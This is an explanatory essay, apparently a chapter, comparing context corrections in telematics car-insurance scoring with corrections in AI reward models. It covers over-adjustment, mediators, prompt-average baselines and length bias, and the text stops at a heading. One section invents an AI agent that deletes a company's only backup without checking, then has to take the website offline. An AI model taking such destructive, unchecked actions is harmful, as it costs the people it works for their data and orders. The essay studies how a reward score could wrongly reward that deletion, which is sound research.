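The subtraction removes anything a prompt adds to both responses' scores, along with any prompt-free reward. Suppose A leads by 3 points under prompt 1 and by 1 point under prompt 2. The context effect is 2 points, so the model responded to the change of prompt. A still scored higher both times, because its average lead of 2 points was too large for that change to reverse. To compare reward models with different scales, the developer can divide each model's effect by the standard deviation of its scores.

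With 400 items, the 95% margin of error on the main statistic is at most about 5 percentage points, and with 100 items it is about 10. Each kind of context, such as the user's expertise or the requested length, needs its own sample. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tested seven judges, found that a judge can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly under one particular condition. Prompts that share the same responses aren't independent items. *RMGAP* has 13,164 prompts but only 1,097 sets of responses, so a margin of error should come from resampling whole sets.

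Some apparent context effects are only reactions to wording. Scoring two or three paraphrases of each prompt shows how much the gap moves when only the wording changes. Formatting errors can also distort the test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker that ends the input, the penalty for a random prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models they checked. A developer who made that mistake could wrongly conclude that a reward model was ignoring its prompt.

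The opposite error comes from responses that are bad in every context. A response with a false date or dangerous advice should lose under both prompts, so the score gap should keep the same sign. Such pairs should be left out of the main statistic, but about 100 of them make a useful control. If the reward model often reverses their order, it is reacting to the prompt in the wrong way.

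## Choosing which context to correct for

When a score ignores context, correcting it for every fact on record can make it worse, partly because a model trained on few examples can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, in *Predictive Modeling for Driver Insurance Premium Calculation using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied 354 commercial drivers in Ireland who had only 62 at-fault claims between them. They trained five machine-learning models to recognise drivers with claims, with and without data on roads, traffic, weather and warnings from driver-assistance systems. The extra data made four of the five models slightly worse at ranking drivers with claims above drivers without. On this measure, the best model fell from 0.63 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. These differences could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that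 the extra data helped.

More claims would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't prevent over-adjustment, which means correcting for a factor that is itself part of the behaviour in question. The mistake is common in medical research. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies with several risk factors. About seven in ten of those studies adjusted every factor for all the others, a practice prone to this error.

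### Imposed, chosen and produced context

To avoid over-adjustment, it helps to ask whether the driver or agent had the context imposed on them, chose it, or produced it through their own earlier behaviour.

A driver has no control over a storm, just as an AI model has no control over a user's request. The storm makes hard braking more likely and separately raises the risk of a crash, so it is a confounder. Comparing drivers in the same weather removes the misleading link it creates between braking and crashes. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls this kind of variable a good control.

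Drivers usually choose their route and whether to travel at night, and agents usually choose their tools. A driver's judgement affects the route, which in turn affects both hard braking and crashes. If the score is meant to measure only how well someone handles the car, the route is a confounder and needs a correction. But a driver who takes a dangerous back road when a motorway is available has shown poor judgement, and correcting for the route removes the effect of that judgement from the score.

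Some context results from earlier behaviour. A driver who follows too closely has to brake hard when the car in front slows down. Braking is the right response at that point, but the driver created the short gap. The gap is a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to its effect. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for a mediator blocks the effect the analyst wants to measure.

An invented example shows how much this correction can hide. Suppose everyone brakes hard 20 times per 1,000 km when following closely and twice per 1,000 km otherwise. A careful driver follows closely for 10% of the distance and a tailgater for 60%, so the careful driver has 3.8 hard brakes per 1,000 km and the tailgater has 12.8. If an insurer compares each of them only with other drivers at the same following distance, both have exactly the expected number, and the tailgater looks as good as the careful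 driver.

An insurer would partly recreate the same problem by correcting for a consequence of the short gap, such as the number of forward-collision warnings, or for a consequence of the crash. For example, crashes cause traffic jams, so correcting for congestion in the hour of a crash partly corrects for the crash itself.

Smit and colleagues show that controlling for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an effect, though researchers often assume that it makes the effect look smaller. In their simulation, more educated women had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking, so the adjustment removed that benefit and left the paths through which education raised the risk.

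### Speeding in town or driving in town

Separating behaviour from place can be hard even with a large dataset. Guillen, Pérez-Marín and Nielsen (2024), in *Pricing weekly motor insurance drivers’ with behavioral and contextual telematics data*, followed 19,214 drivers in Spain over 55 weeks, during which they drove 181 million km and had 922 at-fault claims. Most were young, with an average age of 29, because the insurer had marketed the policy to young people. The weather study by Reig Torra and colleagues used a subset of the same data.

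The records included the distance driven on each type of road, the distance driven at night, and the number of trips on which the driver broke the speed limit. They did not include braking events or congestion. Without congestion data, even speed is hard to interpret because, as Guillen and colleagues point out, a driver who moves slowly through a city may be stuck in traffic rather than driving cautiously.

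The models predicted each week's claims from the previous week's driving, along with age, gender, engine power and distance. Each additional trip with speeding in town was associated with about 5% more claims (p = 0.003). In a separate model, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of urban driving was associated with about 14% more claims (p < 0.001). An increase of one standard deviation in urban speeding was associated with 10% more claims, compared with 36% more for an increase of one standard deviation in the urban share.

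Guillen and colleagues advise against putting the urban share of driving and urban speeding in one model because the two are highly correlated. Someone who drives more in town has more opportunities to speed there. They kept the urban share, which fitted the claims better, and dropped urban speeding. Under the resulting model, a driver who stayed in town all week would pay about 3.7 times as much as one who covered the same distance without entering a town. That price could be reasonable, but the model doesn't show whether people who speed in town are more dangerous than others who drive there just as much.

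A model can include both variables even if they are highly correlated, but its estimates will be less precise. The paper doesn't give the correlation. If it were 0.8, the margin of error for the effect of speeding would be about two-thirds wider than in the separate model, and an effect of 5% per trip would no longer be statistically significant. It might be better to divide the number of speeding trips by the distance driven in town. That rate would still vary with traffic and speed limits, but it wouldn't rise just because someone drove more in town.

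Before adding the urban share, doubling the week's distance was associated with 11% more claims, and afterwards with 30% more. This is probably because people who drive further do a larger share of their driving on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre. Both figures can be correct. If someone drives twice as far, an insurer should expect about 11% more claims if their mix of roads changes as it usually does with distance, and 30% more if the mix stays the same.

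A smaller study, *Can automobile insurance telematics predict the risk of near-miss events?* (Guillen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020), does have braking data. It followed 157 drivers in Greece for about eight weeks each and counted hard braking, acceleration and cornering as near-misses. Each additional 10 percentage points of urban driving was associated with about 27% more hard-braking events per kilometre, after accounting for speeding, night driving and characteristics of the driver and car. Urban driving had no clear link with hard acceleration or cornering. The evidence for the braking link is weaker than its p-value of 0.008 suggests, because the main model treated weeks from the same driver as independent, and the results were unstable in a model that did not.

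Guillen and colleagues attribute the extra braking to dense traffic, which would mean the traffic forces drivers to brake. But they also recommend encouraging drivers to keep a safe distance in cities, which would help only if drivers cause some of the braking themselves. The share of urban driving doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and without crash data, the study couldn't show whether the extra braking came with more crashes.

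Correcting for urban driving removes the effect of whatever city drivers have in common, including any bad habits they share, but someone who follows more closely than other city drivers will still have more hard brakes than expected. Correcting for each driver's own following distance would remove that difference too. It is therefore safer to use measures of context that one driver hardly affects, such as road maps, weather records and the average braking of other cars on the same road.

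### Drivers who can't choose their roads or hours

A nurse driving home from a night shift at 2 a.m. had much less choice about being out than someone driving home from a bar, but their telematics records can look the same. Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You* examined the telematics programmes of the ten largest US car insurers in 2021 and found that all but one used the time of day.

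Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America told Consumer Reports that penalising night driving punishes people who work night shifts. He argued that the time of day can act as a proxy for race, since people of colour hold a disproportionate share of these jobs. Heller and DeLong (2021), in *Watch Where You’re Going*, add that night workers could pay more regardless of how safely they drive. They want insurers to justify each part of a score separately, because a good predictor such as mileage can hide a useless one in the total score. DeLong has also argued that the penalty for night driving often hurts low-income workers most, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Trouble with telematics* (2024).

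The industry replies that night driving is more dangerous. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, which the industry funds, pointed Consumer Reports to government data showing more crashes overnight because of drowsy driving. He also said the pricing affects emergency-room doctors as well as blue-collar workers.

Ben-Shahar (2023), in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, argues that critics should compare telematics with the pricing it replaces. Insurers have traditionally used factors such as credit scores and home ownership, which tend to raise prices for poorer people. Low-income drivers also drive fewer miles, so they subsidise those who drive more. He cites an estimate that almost two-thirds of insured households would pay less if they were charged by the mile, saving an average of $496 a year.

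This estimate is good evidence for charging by distance, but not for scoring people by braking or time of day. City drivers might save under mileage pricing and then lose some of the saving to a braking score, if they brake hard more often per mile as the Greek drivers did.

The evidence on night driving also leaves room for disagreement about the size of the penalty. The average nighttime crash rate combines drunk and drowsy drivers with alert ones, although alert drivers still have to share the road with the others. In the Spanish data, doubling the distance driven at night was associated with less than 1% more at-fault claims, though the difference between some night driving and none could be larger. Consumer Reports found that in most states Progressive counted only routine weekend driving between midnight and 4 a.m., which spares people who work nights during the week.

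Surveys suggest that the public is closer to the critics. Consumer Reports cites a 2019 survey in which half of Americans thought it at least somewhat fair for insurers to use hard braking and sharp turning, but fewer than a third thought so about the time of day. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) found that Americans object when data group together people who differ morally, as the time of day does with the nurse and the drinker who drive at the same hour.

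*Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 999 Dutch adults, who rated pricing by driving behaviour as slightly fairer than neutral and pricing by postcode or town size as unfair. Respondents who thought drivers could influence their premiums also tended to consider the pricing fairer. This doesn't prove that control matters to them, since people who approve of a practice may also rate it more favourably in other respects.

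Part of the dispute comes from treating a driver's premium as a judgment of how well they drive, as in the two-driver example. Crash statistics can justify charging the nurse more, but they don't show that she drives badly. Whether people should pay the full cost of a risk they can't avoid is a political question that the statistics can't settle. California, for example, allows insurers to use telematics only for mileage, however well other measures predict crashes.

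### An agent that deletes its own backup

AI agents can cause their own emergencies too. Suppose a company asks an agent to free some disk space and then upgrade a database. The agent deletes a large file without checking what it is, and so loses the only backup. When the upgrade corrupts the database, the agent has to take the company's website offline and rebuild the data from old logs, losing a day of orders. A second agent deletes temporary files instead, so when the upgrade causes the same corruption, it restores the backup within minutes.

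The table gives invented values for the steps available to each agent after the corruption.

| | Backup deleted | Backup kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step taken | Rebuild from logs: −10 | Restore the backup: −1 |
| Alternative | Keep running on corrupted data: −30 | Rebuild from logs: −10 |
| Average of the two | −20 | −5.5 |
| Step taken minus average | +10 | +4.5 |

A reward model that corrected for the emergency by subtracting the average would give the careless agent 10 points and the careful one 4.5. This correction would reward the careless agent for deleting the backup, because the deletion made the alternatives worse.

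The score should still account for the emergency, because rebuilding from logs was the best step left and a developer wouldn't want to train the agent to carry on with corrupted data. The developer should score the two steps separately. The deletion lowered the best achievable result from −1 to −10, so the agent should lose 9 points for it. The rebuild achieved the best result still possible, so the agent should lose no more points for it. The total of −9 matches the real difference between the agents. If a disk failure had destroyed the backup, the agent would lose no points for either step.

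The 9-point penalty relies on hindsight. If only one upgrade in ten corrupts the database, the expected penalty for the deletion is 0.9 points, which is a fairer measure of the agent's judgement when it deleted the file. With either penalty, the reward model needs the full record of the task to distinguish a deleted backup from a failed disk. This is an inference from the tailgating example, and developers would need to test it on real reward models.

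### Predicting harm and grading conduct

The right correction depends on whether the score is meant to predict harm or to grade conduct.

| Context | To predict harm | To grade conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imposed | Keep its effect in the score | Correct for it |
| Chosen | Keep its effect in the score | Correct for it only if the score isn't meant to cover the choice |
| Produced by earlier behaviour | Keep its effect in the score | Don't correct for it, unless the earlier act gets its own penalty |

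A score that predicts harm can use any fact that is available when the prediction is made and improves predictions on new data, regardless of who is to blame. For example, a monitor that decides whether to pause an AI agent should treat a server without a backup as dangerous, no matter who deleted the backup. A reward model used to train the agent has to consider who deleted it, because it grades the agent's conduct.

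An insurer or developer grading conduct should first decide which choices the score covers, then correct only for what the person or agent couldn't control when making them. A night trip, for example, counts as outside the driver's control if they had no realistic alternative. If the records don't show whether they had one, the insurer can calculate the grade with and without the correction. The uncertainty hardly matters if the two grades are close, but if they are far apart, the insurer should ask the driver about their working hours before relying on either.

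## Comparing behaviour only with behaviour in the same situation

An insurer that corrects for the road has to estimate how much hard braking the road explains. It can divide a driver's count of hard-braking events by exposure or by the number expected on the roads driven, compare drivers on the same stretch of road, or match each driver with similar ones. Reward modelling has a counterpart to each technique. These parallels are inferences from shared arithmetic, since no study appears to have applied an insurer's correction to a reward model.

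### Dividing by distance or by length

Insurers often build exposure into a regression as an offset:

log(expected events) = log(distance) + β₀ + β₁ × behaviour

The model fixes the coefficient of log(distance) at 1, which means assuming that driving twice as far produces twice as many events. That assumption can be badly wrong. In the Spanish data, doubling the distance went with only 11% more claims, which implies a coefficient of about 0.15. An insurer with enough data can estimate the coefficient instead.

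For a language model, the nearest equivalent of distance is the length of the response. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction that subtracts 0.001 times the response's length from its reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.8 on nine benchmarks before training with this correction and 61.4 afterward.

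A likely reason is that length is part of what the reward model should score. Mileage reveals little about how well someone drives, but a response can be too long or too short for its prompt. The flat length penalty also ignores context, since it is the same for an essay as for a yes-or-no question.

Dividing an agent's errors by its number of steps has a similar flaw. If one agent makes two errors in 40 steps and another makes one error in 10 steps on the same task, the first has a lower error rate despite making more errors. Errors per task would be a fairer measure.

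### Observed and expected scores

The ratio of observed to expected events accounts for the kind of road as well as the distance. To get the expected number, the insurer multiplies the average event rate for each type of road by the distance driven on it, then adds up the results. In the two-driver example, the ratio was 0.8 for the careful city driver and 1.5 for the rough motorway driver.

The ratio is unreliable for short records. If hard brakes occur independently, its standard error is about the square root of the observed count divided by the expected count. After 1,000 km, the careful driver's ratio of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.30, so she might have been lucky. After 10,000 km, the standard error is 0.09.

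For reward models, the comparison has to be a difference instead of a ratio, because rewards have no natural zero. If a response scores 6 and the average for its prompt is 4, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 2. Adding 10 to every reward changes the ratio to about 1.14, but leaves the difference and the reward model's preferences the same.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes a correction of this kind. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the base model and scores them with the reward model. During training, these scores determine a penalty, so the policy receives less reward on prompts where the base model already scored well.

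The expected score depends on which model wrote the reference responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski usually averaged the scores of twelve reference responses per prompt, six from a Qwen model and six from a Llama model. When they used only the six from Qwen, the responses selected with the corrected scores had ratings 0.03 to 0.09 points lower. An insurer has the same problem if it calculates normal braking from its own customers and most of them are young.

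Subtracting an average also doesn't correct for differences in spread. *InfAlign* (2024) compared the scores and ranks of 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and found that the relationship between score and rank varied between prompts. A score one point above average could therefore put a response near the top for one prompt and only slightly above the middle for another. Replacing each score with its percentile among the reference responses would correct for this, but it would discard how far apart the scores are.

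### Drivers on one road, responses to one prompt

Road types are crude categories. The merge between Highways 101 and 880, for example, counts as freeway but has about 70 times the usual rate of hard braking. An insurer can avoid the problem by comparing each driver with others on the same short segment, preferably at the same time of day. It should leave the driver's own trips out of the average, or someone who accounts for half the traffic on a quiet lane will be compared largely with themselves. The main drawback is that many segments will have too few other drivers for a reliable average.

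A preference pair already compares behaviour in exactly the same situation, because both responses answer the same prompt. Training algorithms that subtract a prompt's average reward extend this comparison to larger groups of responses. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two, GRPO and RLOO. GRPO uses the average reward of all the responses sampled for the prompt, while RLOO leaves out the response being scored. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's subtraction gives 0.75 to the correct one and −0.25 to each of the others. RLOO gives 1 and −0.33.

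Correcting again for the prompt's average would change nothing here, because that average already cancels. A further adjustment can do harm. GRPO originally also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies differences by 2 on a prompt the policy gets right half the time, and by 4.6 on one it gets right 95% of the time. According to Zeng and colleagues, later work found that the division biases the training objective without improving results.

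Comparing behaviour within a group can only show which behaviour is better than the rest. If all four responses ignore the user's deadline, the least bad one still gets a positive score.

### Agents with unequal tasks

Matching, which Winlaw and colleagues used for crashed cars, helps when a situation rarely recurs. An agent that moves one company's database to a new server may be the only agent to do that exact job. Its developer could compare it with agents on similar jobs, matched on database size, available tools and other facts fixed before the agent started.

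It is hard to know which jobs are similar enough to compare. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that responses to two prompts should remain comparable when the prompts differ by one word but have the same meaning. It also warns that the right reward might change abruptly between prompts. For the agent deciding whether to delete old files, "backup succeeded" and "backup failed" differ by one word but call for opposite actions.

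Scores need a correction when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose two coding agents each complete 100 tasks, and a reward model scores every result from 0 to 10. Other agents average 8 on the routine tasks and 4 on the hard ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine tasks | 20, averaging 8.5 | 80, averaging 7.5 |
| Hard tasks | 80, averaging 4.5 | 20, averaging 3.5 |
| Average reward | 5.3 | 6.7 |
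| Expected reward for the same tasks | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Difference | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A scores one point higher than B on both kinds of task, even though B's average reward is much higher. Subtracting the expected reward puts A ahead.

The correction works this well because each agent beats or misses the average by the same amount on both kinds of task. Suppose agent C scores one point above average on hard tasks and one point below on routine ones. It would get +0.6 with A's tasks and −0.6 with B's. To compare agents fairly, the developer should give them all the same tasks, or at least average each agent's scores separately for each kind of task and combine those averages using the same weights for every agent. The expected scores also need to come from comparable agents. If only weak agents had attempted the hard tasks, the expected score for those tasks would be too low, and any agent given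 hard tasks would look good.

These corrections help most when a developer compares behaviour across different prompts or tasks, but they are the wrong choice for picking the best responses from a mixed pool. In the *Poolwise* experiment, subtracting prompt averages lowered the ratings of the selected responses. Similarly, when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected responses to prompts with checkable instructions, the correction reduced the share that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points. They also tried giving the prompt's average its own weight, chosen using other prompts, and found no clear improvement over the raw scores.

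Another option is to train the reward model on a common scale from the start. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a model trained on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations was better than conventional reward models at scoring good responses above bad ones across different prompts. But in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the responses this model selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the six conventional models.

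### Separating the response from the prompt

None of the corrections above removes prompt-free reward. If a reward model gives two extra points to long answers, that bonus survives a comparison between a long and a short answer to the same prompt. Mao and colleagues, whose prompt-swapping experiment suggested that much of the reward gap was prompt-free, developed a training method to reduce it:

1. Take a preference pair and a set of prompts, including the pair's own.
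2. Under each prompt, calculate the gap between the rewards of the preferred and the rejected response.
3. Find the prompt-free gap d, the single number that makes the two responses equally likely to win, on average over the prompts, once it is subtracted from every gap.
4. Divide the pairs in the current batch into those with small and large values of d, using a cut-off that adapts during training.
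5. Update the reward model on the pairs with small d, and put the others back for possible use later.

The equation for d is

average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = 1/2

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a computer can find d by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

If the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, then the solution is d ≈ 1.06, because σ(0.94), σ(0.44) and σ(−1.56) are about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.17, which average 0.50. The reward model therefore favours the preferred response by about 1.06 points regardless of the prompt. Subtracting this leaves prompt-related gaps of 0.94, 0.44 and −1.56.

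A simple average of the three gaps would be almost the same, at 1.0. The two methods differ more when one gap is extreme. If the first response loses by 1 point under nine prompts and wins by 100 under a tenth, the average gap is 9.1 in its favour. The equation gives d ≈ −0.78, which correctly reflects that the first response usually loses. Mao and colleagues prefer to average probabilities because rewards under different prompts can have different scales.

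Training favours pairs with small or negative d, because the reward model can learn the most about the prompt from them. If d is large and positive, the model already scores the right response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and another update could strengthen that bias. If d is negative, the bias favours the wrong response, and an update will weaken it. For a model biased towards length, many pairs with negative d will be those where people preferred the shorter answer.

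Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset much like the earlier invented example, in which people preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy rose from 50.6% with standard training to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, it rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

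The better reward model also chose better responses. The responses it picked as the best of 32 candidates beat a reference model's responses 44.7% of the time after adjusting for length, compared with 35.8% for those picked by the standard reward model.

These are large gains, but RewardBench doesn't test whether a preference reverses when the prompt changes. A model could improve just by losing a crude bias towards length. Another experiment leaves the same doubt. Mao and colleagues added their reversal pairs, in which an instruction about length reverses the preference, to the training data. Standard training on this mixture gave 46.4% accuracy and their method gave 51.6%, but training without the added pairs gave 52.0%. Their method prevented most of the drop in accuracy from adding the pairs, but these figures give no sign that the model learned anything useful from them.

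### The cost of finding suitable prompts

The prompts used to calculate d should be ones that could plausibly have produced both responses. Mao and colleagues therefore weight each prompt by the probability that it would lead to the two responses. A developer who has the language model that wrote the responses can calculate this probability word by word for every sampled prompt, and needs to do so only once per dataset because the probabilities don't depend on the reward model. The reward gaps have to be recalculated as the reward model changes, so with ten prompts per pair, training needs 20 reward calculations per pair instead of the standard two.

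For responses written by people or by a model the developer can't access, Mao and colleagues use a rough substitute. They give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other sampled prompts. The result depends heavily on that weight. If the first gap in the example with gaps of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 comes from the pair's own prompt, a weight of 80% raises d from 1.06 to about 1.76, and 100% makes the whole gap of 2.0 count as prompt-free.

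Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward may not be the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so they use d to choose training pairs rather than using the prompt-related part as a score. Subtracting d would also erase real differences, since some responses are better under almost any prompt.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response that does what the user wanted should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Using numerical representations of the text, they trained a simple decoder to predict each prompt from each of its responses. The task is most of what the four responses share, while padding and flattery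 vary, so the decoder should learn to rely on the task.

The decoder's error then goes into the training of the reward model. In place of the usual reward gap, the Bradley-Terry formula uses

reward gap + k × (error for preferred response − error for rejected response)

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the current reward gap is 1, which normally leads to an update of strength 0.27. If the preferred response is also the one that fits the prompt better, the added term might be −1, and the strength rises to 0.50. If it fits worse, the term might be +1, and the strength falls to 0.12. The reward model thus learns more from choices that the prompt seems to explain. Once training is over, it works without the decoder.

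In a test on 300 responses, the decoder had a lower error for the original than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But its error distinguished responses people had preferred from those they had rejected no better than chance, at 48.7%. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the signal adds something human choices don't contain. It also means that how well a response fits the prompt, as the decoder measures it, is a very poor guide to which of two ordinary responses is better.

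The table shows average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories. Both teams compared their methods with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Study and model | Standard training | RRM | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 9B | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
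| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise a different average that gives every pair equal weight. On that measure, the larger Gemma model improved from 83.2% to 86.8%, but the smaller one reached only 74.5%, below the 75.5% it got with RRM. Both models became less accurate on safety, with the smaller one falling from 83.2% to 79.1%. The decoder treats a refusal of a dangerous request as off-topic. Lu and colleagues switched off the adjustment for about 7% of training pairs to limit this problem, but it evidently remained.

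The method seems to make reward models better at noticing when a response wanders. The standard 9B model preferred a long response that stayed on topic to one that drifted slightly 50% of the time, and the new model did so 64% of the time. But staying on topic requires little use of context. A technical and a plain answer to a question about a drug would both let the decoder recover the question, and neither would show whether the user was a nurse or a patient. Lu and colleagues also caution that a response can be on topic but factually wrong.

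### Removing a known bias

A developer who already suspects a particular feature, such as length, can try to remove that feature's influence directly. Li and colleagues add a small classifier to the reward model during training. The classifier uses the reward model's internal representations of two responses to predict which is longer. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while making the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible. The same method works for flattery or formatting if the classifier is trained to predict a different label.

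The correction modestly reduced the reward model's correlation between reward and length, from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, because longer responses can contain more useful information and some prompts need them. The policies trained with the corrected reward model improved more clearly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.2 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 61.4 with the flat length penalty, and its responses on another benchmark shortened from 754 to 679 tokens.

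Formatting produced a larger effect. Li and colleagues added a small number of misleading pairs to the training data, in which the responses differed only in that the preferred one was in bold (0.7% of pairs) or in a list (1.4%). After standard training, the reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the correction, both figures were close to 50%.

A correction that is too strong causes over-adjustment. When Li and colleagues made the correction ten times stronger, accuracy on the hard items of a second benchmark rose from 48% to 64%, but accuracy on the easy items fell from 89% to 75%, and performance on RewardBench dropped. Cues such as length are often informative on easy items, so removing them makes those items harder. The correction increased training time by about a third, from 50 to 67 minutes.

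This technique does almost the reverse of correcting for context, because it discourages the reward model from using length on any prompt, including one that asks for a single sentence. The evidence so far doesn't show that this does much damage. The same Llama policy improved from 72.8% to 78.0% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, some of which concern length. A reward model would still need another way to learn when brevity matters.

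### Scores that rest on little data

A correction that compares like with like leaves fewer cases in each comparison, so its results are noisier. Actuaries deal with sparse records by moving each estimate towards the overall average, and moving it further when there are fewer data. They call this credibility weighting. For the ratio of observed to expected hard brakes, a standard version is

adjusted ratio = (observed + k) / (expected + k)

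where k is 1 divided by the variance of drivers' true ratios. If those ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, k is 4. A new customer with 4 hard brakes where 2 were expected has a raw ratio of 2.0, which the formula reduces to 1.33. A long-standing customer with 600 where 400 were expected keeps almost all of a ratio of 1.5. The long-standing customer now has the worse score, which is reasonable given how little the insurer knows about the new one.

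Zeng and colleagues apply the same logic to the average reward for a prompt. Training often uses only a few responses per prompt, so the average is noisy. They move it towards the average for the whole batch, giving the batch average a weight of

v / (s + v)

where v is the variance of a prompt's average due to chance, and s is the variance of the true averages between prompts. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, s is 0.10 and individual rewards for a prompt have a variance of 0.15. With four responses, v is 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375 and the batch average gets a weight of 27%. With 16 responses, it gets 9%. (Their final version leaves out the response being scored, which changes the weights slightly.)

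In tests on mathematics problems, with 64 questions per batch and four responses to each, models trained with this baseline performed better than those trained with RLOO's. *EBPO* (2026) uses a similar formula, and its equations show that the policy can also learn from a hard question when every response is wrong. With the ordinary average as the baseline, every corrected reward would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question. If the baseline instead gives 27% weight to an overall success rate of 50%, each wrong response gets a corrected reward of about −0.14.

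An actuary adjusts the driver's own score, so too much adjustment can hide a bad driver. Zeng and colleagues instead adjust the benchmark that they subtract from the score, and they prove that this leaves the average training update unchanged. A poor choice of weight therefore makes training noisier but does not push it in the wrong direction.

Developers sometimes handle doubtful scores with an uncertainty penalty instead. They train several reward models and subtract some multiple of their disagreement from their average score. Both methods lower high scores, but credibility weighting raises low scores while the penalty lowers them further. Suppose the overall average is 5, and the reward models disagree enough to justify either moving a score halfway to that average or subtracting 2 points. An uncertain 8 becomes 6.5 with credibility weighting and 6 with the penalty, so both methods rank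 it below a 7 that the models agree on. An uncertain 2 becomes 3.5 with credibility weighting, which ranks it above a 3 that the models agree on, and 0 with the penalty, which puts it further below.

A penalty is therefore suitable for choosing responses cautiously, while credibility weighting gives a fairer estimate of how good each one is. Neither can detect missing context. Five reward models trained without knowing the user's profession may agree closely on the wrong answer for a nurse, so the penalty will be small. Credibility weighting hardly changes the score of a commuter with a long record of hard braking at one bad merge. An insurer should therefore correct for the road first, then move the result towards an average.

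## Letting the situation change what counts as good

Subtracting an average can't make a hard brake wrong on an empty road and right when a child runs out. The weight on a behaviour has to depend on the context. In the simplest version,

score(a, c) = w1(c) × f1(a) + w2(c) × f2(a) + …

where each f measures one feature of the action, such as smoothness, and each weight w(c) changes with the situation c. The difficulty is learning the weights for many situations from limited data.

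### Driving records sorted by situation

In *Judge Me in Context*, Moosavi and Ramnath (2023) scored drivers from five US cities using an insurer's records. They turned each trip into 22 grids. One grid shows how often each combination of speed range and acceleration range occurred on roads with limits below 50 miles per hour. Others cover faster roads, daytime, night and turns, and three don't account for context.

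They compared each driver's grids with those of presumably safe drivers, who had gone ten years without an accident or traffic citation. A classifier then used the differences to sort drivers into low and high risk. Because each situation has separate grids, the classifier can treat the same acceleration as a warning sign on a fast road and as normal in town.

The outcome was each driver's number of citations and at-fault accidents over about five years. Moosavi and Ramnath consider these records weak labels, since a careful driver can get a ticket and a reckless one can avoid getting one. So they grouped about 4,000 drivers into two clusters by driving style, once for each grid, and labelled the cluster with fewer records per driver low-risk. They kept the label for drivers who fell into the same risk group often enough and removed the rest from the training data.

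Clustering averages out some of the luck in the records, but it can't remove a bias they share. Citations depend partly on where the police patrol. The records also aren't adjusted for distance driven, so some low-risk drivers may just drive less.

The table shows the average number of records per driver in each group when a neural network classified drivers it had not seen in training.

| Grids used | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
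| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Road type | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Daylight | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Speed and change of direction in turns | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| No context, road type and daylight together | 0.29 | 0.91 |

Combining the grids widened the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.62 records. But the paper's percentages and averages imply that the first row covers about 224 drivers and the last only about 148, so the two gaps come from different sets of drivers. By a rough calculation, the increase of 0.26 has a standard error of 0.18, so it could be due to chance. A second type of classifier showed a larger increase, from 0.24 to 0.58, but it was tested on the same drivers as the first. Moosavi and Ramnath also chose the best of 15 combinations using the drivers on whom they reported the result, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

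Context didn't always help. With both classifiers, grids of speed and acceleration in turns separated the drivers less well than the grids without context. Most of the grids stop at 2.5 metres per second squared or less, about 0.25g, which is below the American insurers' thresholds for a harsh event. The study therefore offers modest evidence for judging ordinary driving in context and little evidence about harsh braking.

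### Planners that change their weights as they drive

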